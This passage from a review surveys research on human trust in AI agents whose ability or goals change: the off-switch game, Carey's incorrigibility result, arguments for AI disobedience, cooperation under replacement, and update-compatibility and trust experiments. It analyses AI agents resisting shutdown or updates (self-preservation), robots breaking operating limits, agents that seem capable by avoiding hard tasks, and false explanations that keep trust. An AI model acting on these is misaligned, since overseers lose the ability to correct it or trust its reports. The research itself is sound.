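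In the worked example, 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to err than it is. If an update improves its judgement so that 90 per cent of the actions it proposes are good, it should defer only if *e* is below 0.1. A human who errs in 20 per cent of cases would have a veto over the old version but not the new one, although she hasn't changed and the robot still aims to do what is best for her. She would also lose her veto if an update made the robot equally confident without making it more accurate.

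Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is safer to switch off but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's response is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn the same thing by reading her email, it could disable the switch, read the email and still get 6.

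*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind will respond correctly to shutdown requests under a set of conditions, including that the human never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. These conditions are sufficient, so an agent that doesn't meet them won't necessarily resist. But people often want an off switch because they may notice something the agent has missed, and in that case the second condition doesn't hold.

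### Obedience and error

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) questions whether people should want complete obedience by comparing a robot that always follows orders with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human prefers and acts on its best estimate. Unless the human always gives the best possible order, the second robot can serve her preferences better, but only by sometimes disobeying. If its model of her is correct, the best robot is completely obedient only when she never makes a mistake.

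In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned about the human's preferences, until it followed her only when her order was the best one. It took longer to learn from less rational humans, but eventually outperformed an obedient robot by the most when the human was least rational. Early obedience is therefore a poor guide to later obedience. Someone who saw such a robot follow 50 orders in a row might expect it to follow the next, but the theory predicts that it will obey less as it learns more. She could judge the robot by its results instead, but that is difficult if it disobeys because her judgement is worse than its own.

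Milli and colleagues also studied robots with a mistaken model of the human's preferences. A robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant details. As a partial check, they suggest watching for early disobedience. A robot using one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow its first order, so if it doesn't, its model is probably incomplete. Since mistaken models are likely, they recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

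Carey (2017) gives a more serious warning in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with her. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's goal, so that it counts the −50 as +54.

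A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, because the action now seems better in both cases. The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of games. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in all the others, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot may learn from her order to stop which preferences she has, but because its goal has the wrong sign, neither possibility gives it a reason to stop.

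If engineers hard-code the switch so that the robot must obey it, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a robot that can avoid the switch will do so. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a robot with the right goal shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward only matches what the robot would otherwise expect, even a slight gain from avoiding the switch makes it refuse shutdown, while a slight loss makes it accept. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something much smaller than the robot's whole system of goals and beliefs, such as one module that engineers can verify.

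*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate over whether disobedience is a feature or a bug. The two results are compatible, because disobedience helps the human when the robot's picture of her is right and her order is wrong, but harms her when her order is right and the robot's picture is wrong. A person whose agent has just refused an order may not know which has happened. She also can't use the models to judge which is more likely, because they describe systems that calculate openly with probabilities and rewards, while developers train today's language-model agents without explicitly listing what each user wants. The off-switch game is still a useful warning that even a well-intentioned agent of this kind may stop deferring when it becomes confident.

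### Cooperation with an agent that may be replaced

Hardin's account requires the agent to have something to lose if the relationship ends, but not to share anyone's goals. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a person and an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

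In a single round, defecting always scores more. In a repeated game, each player can follow a policy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14.

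Now suppose that after each round there is a 50% chance that the developer replaces the agent's policy, and that the agent gives no weight to what its successor receives. The agent then has a 50% chance of playing the next round, so its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Cooperation is now worth about 5.5 points and defection about 5.8, so the agent defects.

This example is hypothetical and assumes that the agent tries to maximise its own points, that each side can see what the other did, and that nobody else can punish a defection. Trust-game experiments can test how people treat an AI partner, but an agent's reasons for cooperating depend on how its developer built it. The example also leaves open whether the successor remembers earlier rounds. If it doesn't, the person has less reason to cooperate too, because a new version won't punish her for cheating the old one.

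A replacement rate of 0.5 is very high. With an initial factor of 0.9, cooperation survives if the chance of replacement is at most about 44 per cent per round. If a user deals with an agent an average of 50 times between updates, the chance is 2 per cent per round, and the factor falls only to 0.88. Ordinary updates would therefore end cooperation only if the agent already gave little weight to the future, or if it knew when the next update was coming. In the last round before a known replacement, the agent would have nothing to lose by defecting. A person who foresaw this would have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Announcing the date of an update helps users adjust their trust, but in this model it would also remove a self-interested agent's reason to cooperate.

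Users of current agents may do better to look for encapsulated interest in the developer, which remains after each update and loses money if customers leave. It therefore has a reason to take their interests seriously, though a weaker one if they have no alternative. Cook, Hardin and Levi attribute much cooperation to arrangements that people make to support a relationship they both expect to gain from. Economists call these arrangements credible commitments. For example, a developer could promise to notify customers of every update and keep the old version available for a month, and agree to pay a penalty if it broke the promise.

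If the agent itself has a stake in the relationship, it has a reason to treat people well, but also a reason to resist their control, which is a serious disadvantage. In the example, the future is worth 30 points to a cooperative agent that nobody will replace, and less than 6 to one that faces replacement half the time, so the agent would gain a great deal by preventing the update.

### Handlers and meaningful control

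If neither shared goals nor self-interest is dependable, people can try to keep the power asymmetry and use it better. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who work with autonomous, opaque AI systems in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers, like dog handlers. Such systems adapt to their surroundings with limited knowledge, so they will always be somewhat unpredictable. A list of dos and don'ts therefore isn't enough to use them safely. A handler needs training and judgement, and remains responsible for what the system does.

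Wood also uses the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system that hits every enemy vehicle may earn high performance trust. One that holds fire when civilians are near will hit fewer vehicles but may deserve more moral trust. An update can therefore increase one kind of trust while reducing the other, and a single trust rating could hide both changes. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might distrust a lethal drone that soldiers in a conventional war would trust.

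Wood hopes that people will eventually treat these systems as collaborators. He offers the animal analogy as a starting point and accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways. The analogy is weakest for an agent that changes. A handler may spend years getting to know a dog, and its temperament won't change overnight because the breeder decides it should. A developer can change an AI agent that quickly and leave the handler responsible for the result. Holding her responsible would be unfair unless someone had told her about the change and given her time to learn how the new version behaves.

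Meaningful human control is a broader attempt to keep AI systems answerable to people, even when nobody approves each action. Chiou and Jessica Lee describe a version with two parts. Tracking means the system adjusts its decisions to human moral reasons. Tracing means people can follow a decision back to the humans who designed, deployed or operated the system. They consider both important but insufficient, because complete control is impossible in an open environment and neither addresses problems that arise during a task. They also warn that a person with too many options or too much information may hand her work to the machine, along with her sense of responsibility for it. She would still have the authority to intervene but would be less likely to use it.

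For someone who can't stop an agent in time, tracking offers more protection than tracing because it could prevent a harm, while tracing helps establish who should answer for it, usually after it has happened. But tracking can prevent harm only if the agent has understood the human reasons correctly. Carey's robot would fail here too, because it would adjust its decisions to a mistaken version of what the human wanted.

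### Agents that may refuse

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also uses dogs to argue for giving machines more independence. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse dangerous commands, so if a blind handler tells a dog to cross the road when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Mirsky wants AI teammates to have a similar ability, because a completely obedient agent can't protect people from their own mistakes.

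Mirsky describes five steps, from earlier work with Peter Stone, by which an agent could decide when to disobey. The agent starts with a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe. It then works out the handler's current goal and her plan for reaching it. Next it checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the agent can ask a question, suggest another plan or, if necessary, override her. A guide robot might see that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage, and propose a different route before they get there.

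How far an agent may go depends on its level of autonomy, which Mirsky ranks from 0 to 5. At level 1 it can offer help that nobody asked for, and at level 2 it can ignore an order, as the guide dog does at the kerb. At level 3 it can temporarily take control. At level 4 it may break the limits on its own operation, so a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, disobedience would mean rejecting its whole mission.

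The case for disobedience is strongest at the lower levels. When a guide dog refuses to move, the handler can wait, question the refusal or find another way across. A robot that breaks out of its enclosure has made a decision that people had deliberately reserved for themselves, and some deployed agents have exceeded their authority without an emergency to justify it. Mirsky also counts OpenAI's change to make ChatGPT less sycophantic as level 2 disobedience. This uses the term too loosely, because a program can tell someone she is wrong and still do everything she asks.

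Even a simple right to refuse orders needs testing after an update. Suppose a person gives a guide robot 100 orders, 10 of them dangerous, and it refuses nine of the dangerous ones and five of the safe ones. Nine avoided accidents easily outweigh five needless delays. If an update raises the needless refusals to 40, she may start overriding every refusal, including the nine that would have protected her. She would then be less safe, even though the robot still refuses as many dangerous orders as before.

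Mirsky suggests that people may attribute higher status and more power to an agent that disobeys to prevent harm, and that the relationship can then move from strict hierarchy towards mutual influence. Wood's handlers could accept some of this shift, because a guide dog has authority over one kind of decision, the handler knows this in advance, and she can still take off the harness. An AI agent could similarly have the right to refuse a task but not to refuse a shutdown.

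Even that rule may need exceptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines good shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances, because what is desirable can vary between them. A self-driving car that stopped immediately in fast traffic when a passenger pressed a button would obey her but put her life at risk. But someone has to decide in advance which circumstances count, and their list will cover only the situations they imagined, which is the weakness Baier found in contracts.

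## Experiments in which the AI's ability or behaviour changes

The models of trust and obedience above mostly describe how an ideal person or agent would respond to a change. To find out how people do respond, researchers can change an AI's ability at a chosen moment and observe what its partners do. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues at the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan ran the founding experiment of this kind. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team of person and AI perform worse.

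### A more accurate partner

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the group's workshop paper on the same work, gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients and has stopped checking its predictions for them. Its developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. If a tenth of her patients are elderly and all the errors fall among them, the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in five.

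To study this without the complication of medical expertise, Bansal and colleagues built a game. Online workers sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, Marvin recommended a label, and the player either accepted it or chose to "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. The true labels were random, so players couldn't get better at sorting and could only learn to recognise when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

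Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and its errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on every object that was both blue and square. Players would earn nothing on average by accepting everything (0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16 = 0) and nothing by computing everything, so they had to learn the rule to make money.

The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent for three groups of players:

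- One group kept the same rule, so Marvin failed on the same kind of object but less often.
- Another group received a compatible update. The new rule added a condition, so Marvin might now fail only on blue squares that were also small.
- The remaining group received an incompatible update, with errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

The compatible update improved the team's performance, but the incompatible update left teams worse off than if there had been no update. Players' earnings levelled off once they had learned the original rule, fell when the update came, and then levelled off again.

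Under these rewards, an incompatible update could cost a player most of her earnings. A player who knows exactly which objects the old version gets wrong accepts Marvin's advice on the other 80 per cent and earns 0.8 × $0.04 = $0.032 an object. Suppose the update fixes every old error but introduces new errors on 15 per cent of all objects, all of them among those where she trusts Marvin. If she plays as before, she earns 0.65 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.002 an object. These figures are calculated for an extreme case, and Bansal and colleagues did not measure them.

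| What the player does | Earnings per object before the update | Earnings per object after it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wherever the old version was right | $0.032 | $0.002 |
| Accepts everything | $0 | $0.010 |
| Computes everything | $0 | $0 |
| Knows the current version's errors exactly | $0.032 | $0.034 |

After the update, relying on what she knows about Marvin lowers her earnings. A newcomer who accepted everything Marvin recommended would earn five times as much.

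The table also suggests that the experiment gave incompatible updates little chance of success. Even a player who learned the new rule at once would gain only $0.002 an object from the update, or $0.15 over the last 75 rounds. Accepting a single new error would cost her $0.20 compared with the old version, which would have been right about that object. She would need about 100 more objects to make up for it. The rewards aren't unreasonable, since in many jobs an error loses far more than a success gains. But someone who used the same AI for years could eventually gain more from the update than she lost.

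The difficulty of the new rule may also have caused part of the loss. The incompatible update replaced a two-feature rule with a three-feature rule, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learn rules with fewer features more easily. The compatible rule was just as complicated, but players could safely ignore its extra condition.

### Scoring and training for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

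C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. They write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but by their formula it would be 65/80, or 0.81, in the extreme case above. An accurate new version makes too few errors for the score to fall far. The score for the doctor's AI could not fall below 93/95, or 0.98. A developer who saw that score might think the update is harmless, but its effect on the doctor depends on whether the few new errors fall among patients she no longer checks.

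Under a second definition, an update is locally compatible with a particular user if the AI is still right in every case where it used to be right and she trusted it. The same update can therefore be compatible with a cautious user and incompatible with her more trusting colleague. A developer with thousands of customers can't track what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues suggest minimising new errors for all users.

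They then tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. For each of three tasks, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on 200 examples and a newer version on 5,000. They did this separately with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The performance figures below are the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

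| Task | Logistic regression: performance | Compatibility | Neural network: performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Performance rose in all six cases, but compatibility was far from perfect in every one. The worst score was 0.40, for predicting deaths with logistic regression, which means that the new version got 60 per cent of the old version's correct cases wrong. If the old version was right in more than 62.5 per cent of cases, the new one was less accurate overall. The new version may have been better at ranking patients by risk but worse at giving yes-or-no answers. With a neural network, the score for the same task was 0.76.

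The old versions were also trained on only two hundred examples, so they were probably erratic. An update to a mature product might disturb its users less. Still, the scores show that ordinary training does nothing to protect what users have learned, because it doesn't take the old version into account.

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty for new errors. Training normally tries to minimise a loss L, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the right answer. They replace it with

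L + λD

where D equals L on cases the old version got right and 0 on all others. The developer chooses λ. With λ = 2, a mistake counts three times as much if the old version got the case right. For example, if the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With the penalty it is 1.53 where the old version was right, but still 0.51 where the old version was wrong.

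A larger λ gives more compatibility and less accuracy. In the tests with logistic regression, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this pushed it towards the old version's mistakes too.

Language-model agents would make both the score and the game harder to use. An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even if nobody has changed it. If it succeeds at random on 90 per cent of attempts at every task, its compatibility score with itself is 0.9. Anyone repeating the experiment with such an agent would need this score as a baseline to avoid mistaking random failures for incompatibility. Players could also learn less about an agent whose errors didn't follow a rule, so they would lose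 less from an update.

### Ability that rises and falls

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) compared people whose automated partner changed in ability on most trials with people whose partner changed only occasionally. Eighty participants searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles while the partner covered the same grid. Participants had 20 seconds, which was too short to see the whole grid. The partner then reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the odd circles it had found. Each percentage had its own colour, and participants could work out for themselves which colour went with which percentage. The partner also moved in one of three ways: in rows, at random or straight to each odd circle. After every trial, participants estimated the total number of odd circles, saw the right answer and rated their trust.

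Everyone completed 63 trials in three blocks. In one group, the searcher's ability varied within each block while its way of moving stayed the same. In the other group, its ability stayed the same for 21 trials at a time while its way of moving varied. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest was 0 and their highest was 1.

| Odd circles reported | Average trust when ability varied within blocks | Average trust when ability changed between blocks |
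|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Trust followed ability in both groups, but ability explained only about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. Adding information about earlier trials reduced the typical error in predicting trust on the next trial from 0.097 to 0.067 where ability varied within blocks, and from 0.062 to 0.048 where it didn't. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to recent experience, which the simplest Beta model does not allow for. The order of events clearly made a difference, but the experiment did not produce a general rule for how, as a model fitted to one group predicted the other little better than ability alone did, or slightly worse.

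Because the searchers had different colours, participants could treat them as three agents with fixed abilities and learn each one's record separately. The experiment therefore provides only limited evidence about updates, since a user whose coding tool has changed overnight usually gets no such signal.

Failures are more obvious in experiments with robots. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table and could stop it before it picked up an object. Their trust rose gradually as it succeeded and fell when it failed. When they stopped it, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly, which makes sense because someone who intervenes never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded.

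*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment on robots that feed and wash people. Younger adults trusted the feeding robot less once it began to make mistakes, and their trust stayed low as the mistakes continued. Older adults were more likely to judge the robot on its cost, its ethics or whether they found it acceptable. None of the older participants had used a robot before, so their inexperience may explain this difference better than their age.

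Two errors may change how people use a robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered objects and gathered information. Trust rose quickly after a success and fell sharply after a failure, and after repeated errors people became less willing to give the robot another task. The robot's facial expressions and sounds made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability.

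People don't always react so strongly to a change in ability. In *Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, 31 participants guessed where photographs had been taken, with advice from an AI and a supposed human teammate. Bailey had in fact prepared both sets of advice with ChatGPT. The AI was right 90 per cent of the time in two blocks of ten photographs and 60 per cent in the other two, and participants saw the right answer after every guess. They were less accurate when the AI was less reliable, but their average trust in it was only about three to six points lower on a scale of 100.

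Participants also overrated the "human", who was right only 30 per cent of the time. They scored the human's performance between 64 and 71 out of 100, and gave higher scores when the AI was less reliable, although the human's own record hadn't changed. In two of the three groups, they rated the human above an AI that was right twice as often. A teammate might be wrong about the city but right about the country, which may have made people more generous. Still, the ratings suggest that people judge a teammate partly by comparison with the rest of the team. If so, updating one agent can change people's opinion of a teammate whose performance hasn't changed.

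### Teaching a machine that learns

People who teach a robot cause some of the changes in its behaviour. They can tell it what to do, or let it try and then judge the result. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) report that people choose between these methods according to the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and whether their trust in it is growing or shrinking. This is sensible, because neither a learner's latest attempt nor its whole record is a good guide alone.

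Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, start from the observation that people change how they teach when a robot's performance changes. A robot's errors therefore influence the lessons it gets next. Two identical robots could end up with different abilities if, after the same early mistake, one teacher gives clearer instructions and the other gives up.

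The evidence on whether teaching increases trust is mixed. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, found that teaching a robot increased people's trust in it, even when the robot learned imperfectly. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied a system that asked its users for corrections, and found that giving feedback made people trust the system less and think it less accurate.

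One possible explanation is that people who correct a system spend their time looking at its errors, while people who teach a robot interactively can see it respond. An experiment could test this by holding the number of errors constant and varying only whether people see their corrections take effect. Until someone settles the question, developers shouldn't assume that a feedback button will make users trust their product.

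Increasing trust through teaching isn't always good, either. When the learner is imperfect, a teacher may come to trust it because she has put effort into it, and then rely on it for things it still can't do. Machine-learning systems also sometimes lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a robot learns to recognise a new medicine bottle and forgets an old one, its teacher has no reason to test it on the old one again, so she may keep relying on it where it now fails, as can happen after an incompatible update.

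### Agents that adapt to their teammates

An agent can also change its behaviour to suit the people it works with. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues (2023) asked 103 people to consider ten short descriptions of an AI teammate helping to respond to security incidents, and interviewed 22 of them. The researchers concluded that a team could set the agent's autonomy according to the stage of the work, giving it more freedom where tasks are predictable and follow formal procedures. In Bailey's example of a cyberattack, the AI would detect threats by itself but involve people in decisions about how to contain or remove them.

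Participants in this study had to imagine the agent they were judging, so they could say which arrangement they would prefer but not how well they would keep track of it. Whenever an agent's autonomy changes, its teammates need to check different things. Someone who approves of the plan may still forget, during an attack, that the agent has started waiting for her decision.

Bailey mainly asked whether an AI should match its user's preferred communication style. Participants said beforehand whether they liked teammates to be friendly or formal, and brief or detailed. The AI then matched their preferences, did the opposite or used a style chosen at random. It kept that style throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of a good or bad fit and did not show people an agent adapting.

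With the more reliable AI, average trust was 73 out of 100 for the matching style, 75 for the random style and 64 for the opposite style. Compared with the random style, the opposite style lowered trust, but the matching style didn't raise it. If this result is right, an unwelcome change of tone could reduce trust in an agent more than a large drop in reliability did in the same experiment. But each group had only about ten people. Everyone in the matching group also preferred a friendly teammate, while most people in the opposite group preferred a formal one, so the difference in trust may simply reflect that people who like formality are less trusting.

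An agent can also adapt to how much its partner trusts it. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot and a person balanced a pendulum together, and the robot sometimes unbalanced it on purpose to make the person more involved. Users did five trials with this robot and five with one that followed a different strategy. The deliberate disturbances led people to take a larger part in the task.

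This is useful if people have become too passive, but it makes the robot's performance a worse guide to its ability. A user counting successes and failures would count a deliberate wobble as a failure. The designers also assumed that people learn from what the robot does. If they don't, simpler strategies can outperform this one, because the robot disturbs the pendulum without teaching them anything.

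Flathmann and McNeese, in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, report an experiment with 60 participants in which people adjusted to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed. They argue that designers should make use of this ability instead of expecting the AI to do all the adapting. However, the incompatible update still left Bansal's players worse off, even though they adjusted to it and their performance stabilised. Nols, Ulfert and Gevers, in *Old Theories, New Teams*, observe that teams of humans and autonomous agents often struggle to adapt when conditions change.

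### Short sessions and simple games

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of empirical work, found that researchers often study single stages of teamwork or particular problems such as trust calibration. They pay less attention to how teams adapt, although real teams have to. Even experiments designed to study change are usually brief. Bansal's players had 75 rounds to learn how Marvin behaved and another 75 to unlearn it. Dekarske's participants spent 21 minutes searching with their automated partners, and Bailey's saw 40 photographs. A person who has used an agent for a year has much stronger habits, which could make her slower to notice an update, but colleagues may also warn her about it.

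In all three experiments, people learned the right answer almost immediately, which could make the harm from updates look smaller than it would be in ordinary work. A programmer may not discover for weeks that her agent has introduced a bug, and by then she may have accepted hundreds of similar changes. Bansal's players also had no expertise of their own, which could make the harm look too large. A doctor might notice that a prediction about an elderly patient looks strange even if she doesn't know that the AI has changed.

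These experiments also measure different things. Bansal and colleagues measured reliance by recording whether players accepted Marvin's advice. Under their reward scheme, accepting is worthwhile only if the player thinks Marvin is at least 80 per cent likely to be right about the object. A fall in her confidence from 99 to 85 per cent could leave all her decisions unchanged, while a fall from 81 to 79 per cent could change all of them. A drop in acceptance after an update therefore doesn't measure how much trust she has lost.

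Dekarske and colleagues warn that asking participants about their trust may lead them to judge an agent more critically. Bailey collected trust ratings and asked whether the AI or the human had influenced each decision more. The two measures agreed closely, but someone might have chosen the AI's answer only because they distrusted the human.

Participants in these games also had little at stake. Trust in the full sense includes a willingness to be vulnerable, but Bansal's players could lose at most 16 cents by accepting a label.

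## Experiments in which the AI states its own goals or departs from the human's

In Bansal's game, Marvin's advice and the player's earnings both depended on correct labels, so the player only had to learn when Marvin was likely to be wrong. When an agent has aims of its own, its human partner also has to work out what the agent is trying to do and whether she shares that aim. In most experiments on this problem, a robot in a video or simulated mission announces an aim or does something its human partner didn't ask for.

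### What a stated goal can prove

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a video of a robot guard at work and asked them to judge it. The robot let visitors in if it could verify their credentials and otherwise told them to return to a security checkpoint. It also carried a nonlethal weapon, which it used on one of the three visitors, who was secretly working with the researchers. The experiment combined two levels of robot reliability with four levels of stated social intent, and about 40 people saw each combination.

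The robot's reliability affected both how much participants trusted it and how trustworthy they thought it was. The reported effect of its stated intent was on perceived trustworthiness. Participants may have thought better of the robot because of its stated aims without becoming more willing to depend on it. But the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of stated intent on trust, because it had only about 80 people for each version of intent, compared with about 160 at each level of reliability. By a standard calculation, groups of 160 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, while groups of 80 give the same chance only if the difference is 0.44.

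Participants had no way to check what the robot was really aiming at. A statement is evidence of an aim only if an agent with that aim is more likely to make it than an agent without it. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a robot's makers put visitors' safety first. Makers who do so have the robot announce it 95 per cent of the time, but other makers also like how it sounds and do the same 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing the announcement should raise her estimate to

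0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 0.71

which is hardly a change. If a false claim could land a company in court, so that only 30 per cent of the careless makers risked it, the same words would raise her estimate to 0.88. The information comes from the penalty, as with the credible commitments that a developer can make to its customers.

A robot's stated goal can be useful even when it proves nothing, because people can compare it with the robot's behaviour. If a guard robot's stated policy is to use its weapon only on people who threaten others, and it fires at a man with an expired pass, anyone watching can see that something is wrong. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* suggests that information about a robot's intent-based programming could make the public more willing to accept robots that use force, but false information could have the same effect.

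### Inferring an agent's aims from its choices

People can also judge an agent by what it chooses to do. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested how 400 online participants did this with a simulated drone. The drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Before each flight, participants could let the drone choose the location or give up three points to choose it themselves. Half believed they were working with a robot and half with another player, but the same software made the decisions for both groups.

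Xie and colleagues tested drones that combined high or low ability with bold or cautious risk-taking. High-ability drones always succeeded in clear weather, but succeeded 83 per cent of the time in rain and 66 per cent in thunderstorms. Low-ability drones succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Bold drones tried for more targets even when success was unlikely, while cautious drones favoured targets where success was likely. After five searches, participants decided whether to let the drone handle mapping and firefighting tasks, this time without seeing the results.

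Participants noticed that the drones differed in ability and risk-taking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated ability at 0.52 for capable drones and 0.29 for weak ones, and risk-taking at 0.66 for bold drones and 0.42 for cautious ones. At the end, 61 per cent of those who thought they were working with a robot picked the right description of it from four options.

Whether people then delegated to the drone depended on their own attitude to risk. Xie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the decisions, and its coefficients allow a rough calculation of how often a typical participant would delegate to a drone she rated at 0.5 for ability:

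| Location the participant would choose | Drone seems cautious (0.42) | Drone seems bold (0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| The safer one | 75% | 66% |
| The riskier one | 60% | 72% |

Boldness in the drone made cautious participants less willing to delegate to it and bold participants more willing. According to the same model, the difference between the average ability ratings of weak and capable drones would change a cautious participant's chance of delegating by only about four percentage points. A model that used only people's overall trust in the drone fitted their decisions much worse, so a single trust score leaves out much of what determines whether someone hands over a task.

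Caution could also hide a lack of ability. The weak, cautious drone went to easier locations and so succeeded more often than a weak, bold one. When participants believed that another person was choosing the locations, more than half mistook the cautious drone for a capable one. An AI agent that chooses its own tasks could likewise seem more capable than it is by avoiding hard ones.

The "intention" in this experiment was only a risk preference, and the drone's choices always reflected it, so participants didn't encounter an agent that behaved well only while someone was scoring it. They also reported trusting the supposed human more than the robot, but didn't delegate to the human significantly more often.

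### Departures from the plan

As robots gain autonomy, people can tell them what to achieve and let them decide how. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, point out that a robot may then behave in ways the person didn't expect. Such behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, so apologising for it may be inappropriate.

*Explanations and trust* (2023) describes an online experiment in which 148 participants watched videos of a search-and-rescue robot. The robot followed its planned route on one search and left it on another, and it had a debriefing with its human partner after each. After the unexpected detour, the robot gave one of four kinds of explanation, so about 37 participants heard each kind.

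After the detour, participants trusted the robot less and gave it lower ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity. They also held the robot more responsible for what had happened and the human less. Explanations limited the decline in trust most when they attributed the detour to something the robot had detected around it.

The ability ratings fell too, even though a robot that goes round a collapsed staircase is doing its job well. Someone who sees only the detour can't distinguish it from a navigation fault, so some loss of trust is reasonable. An explanation helps by adding the missing information, as it did in the experiment on an unmanned aircraft's route planner.

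However, participants couldn't check the robot's explanation, just as visitors couldn't check the guard's intentions. An explanation like "The stairs had collapsed" is at least specific enough for a partner to know where to look, unlike "I found a better route". To find out whether explanations help people calibrate their trust, researchers could make some of them false and give participants a chance to discover this. If false explanations still protected trust as well as true ones, designers could use them to keep users' trust in a robot that didn't deserve it.

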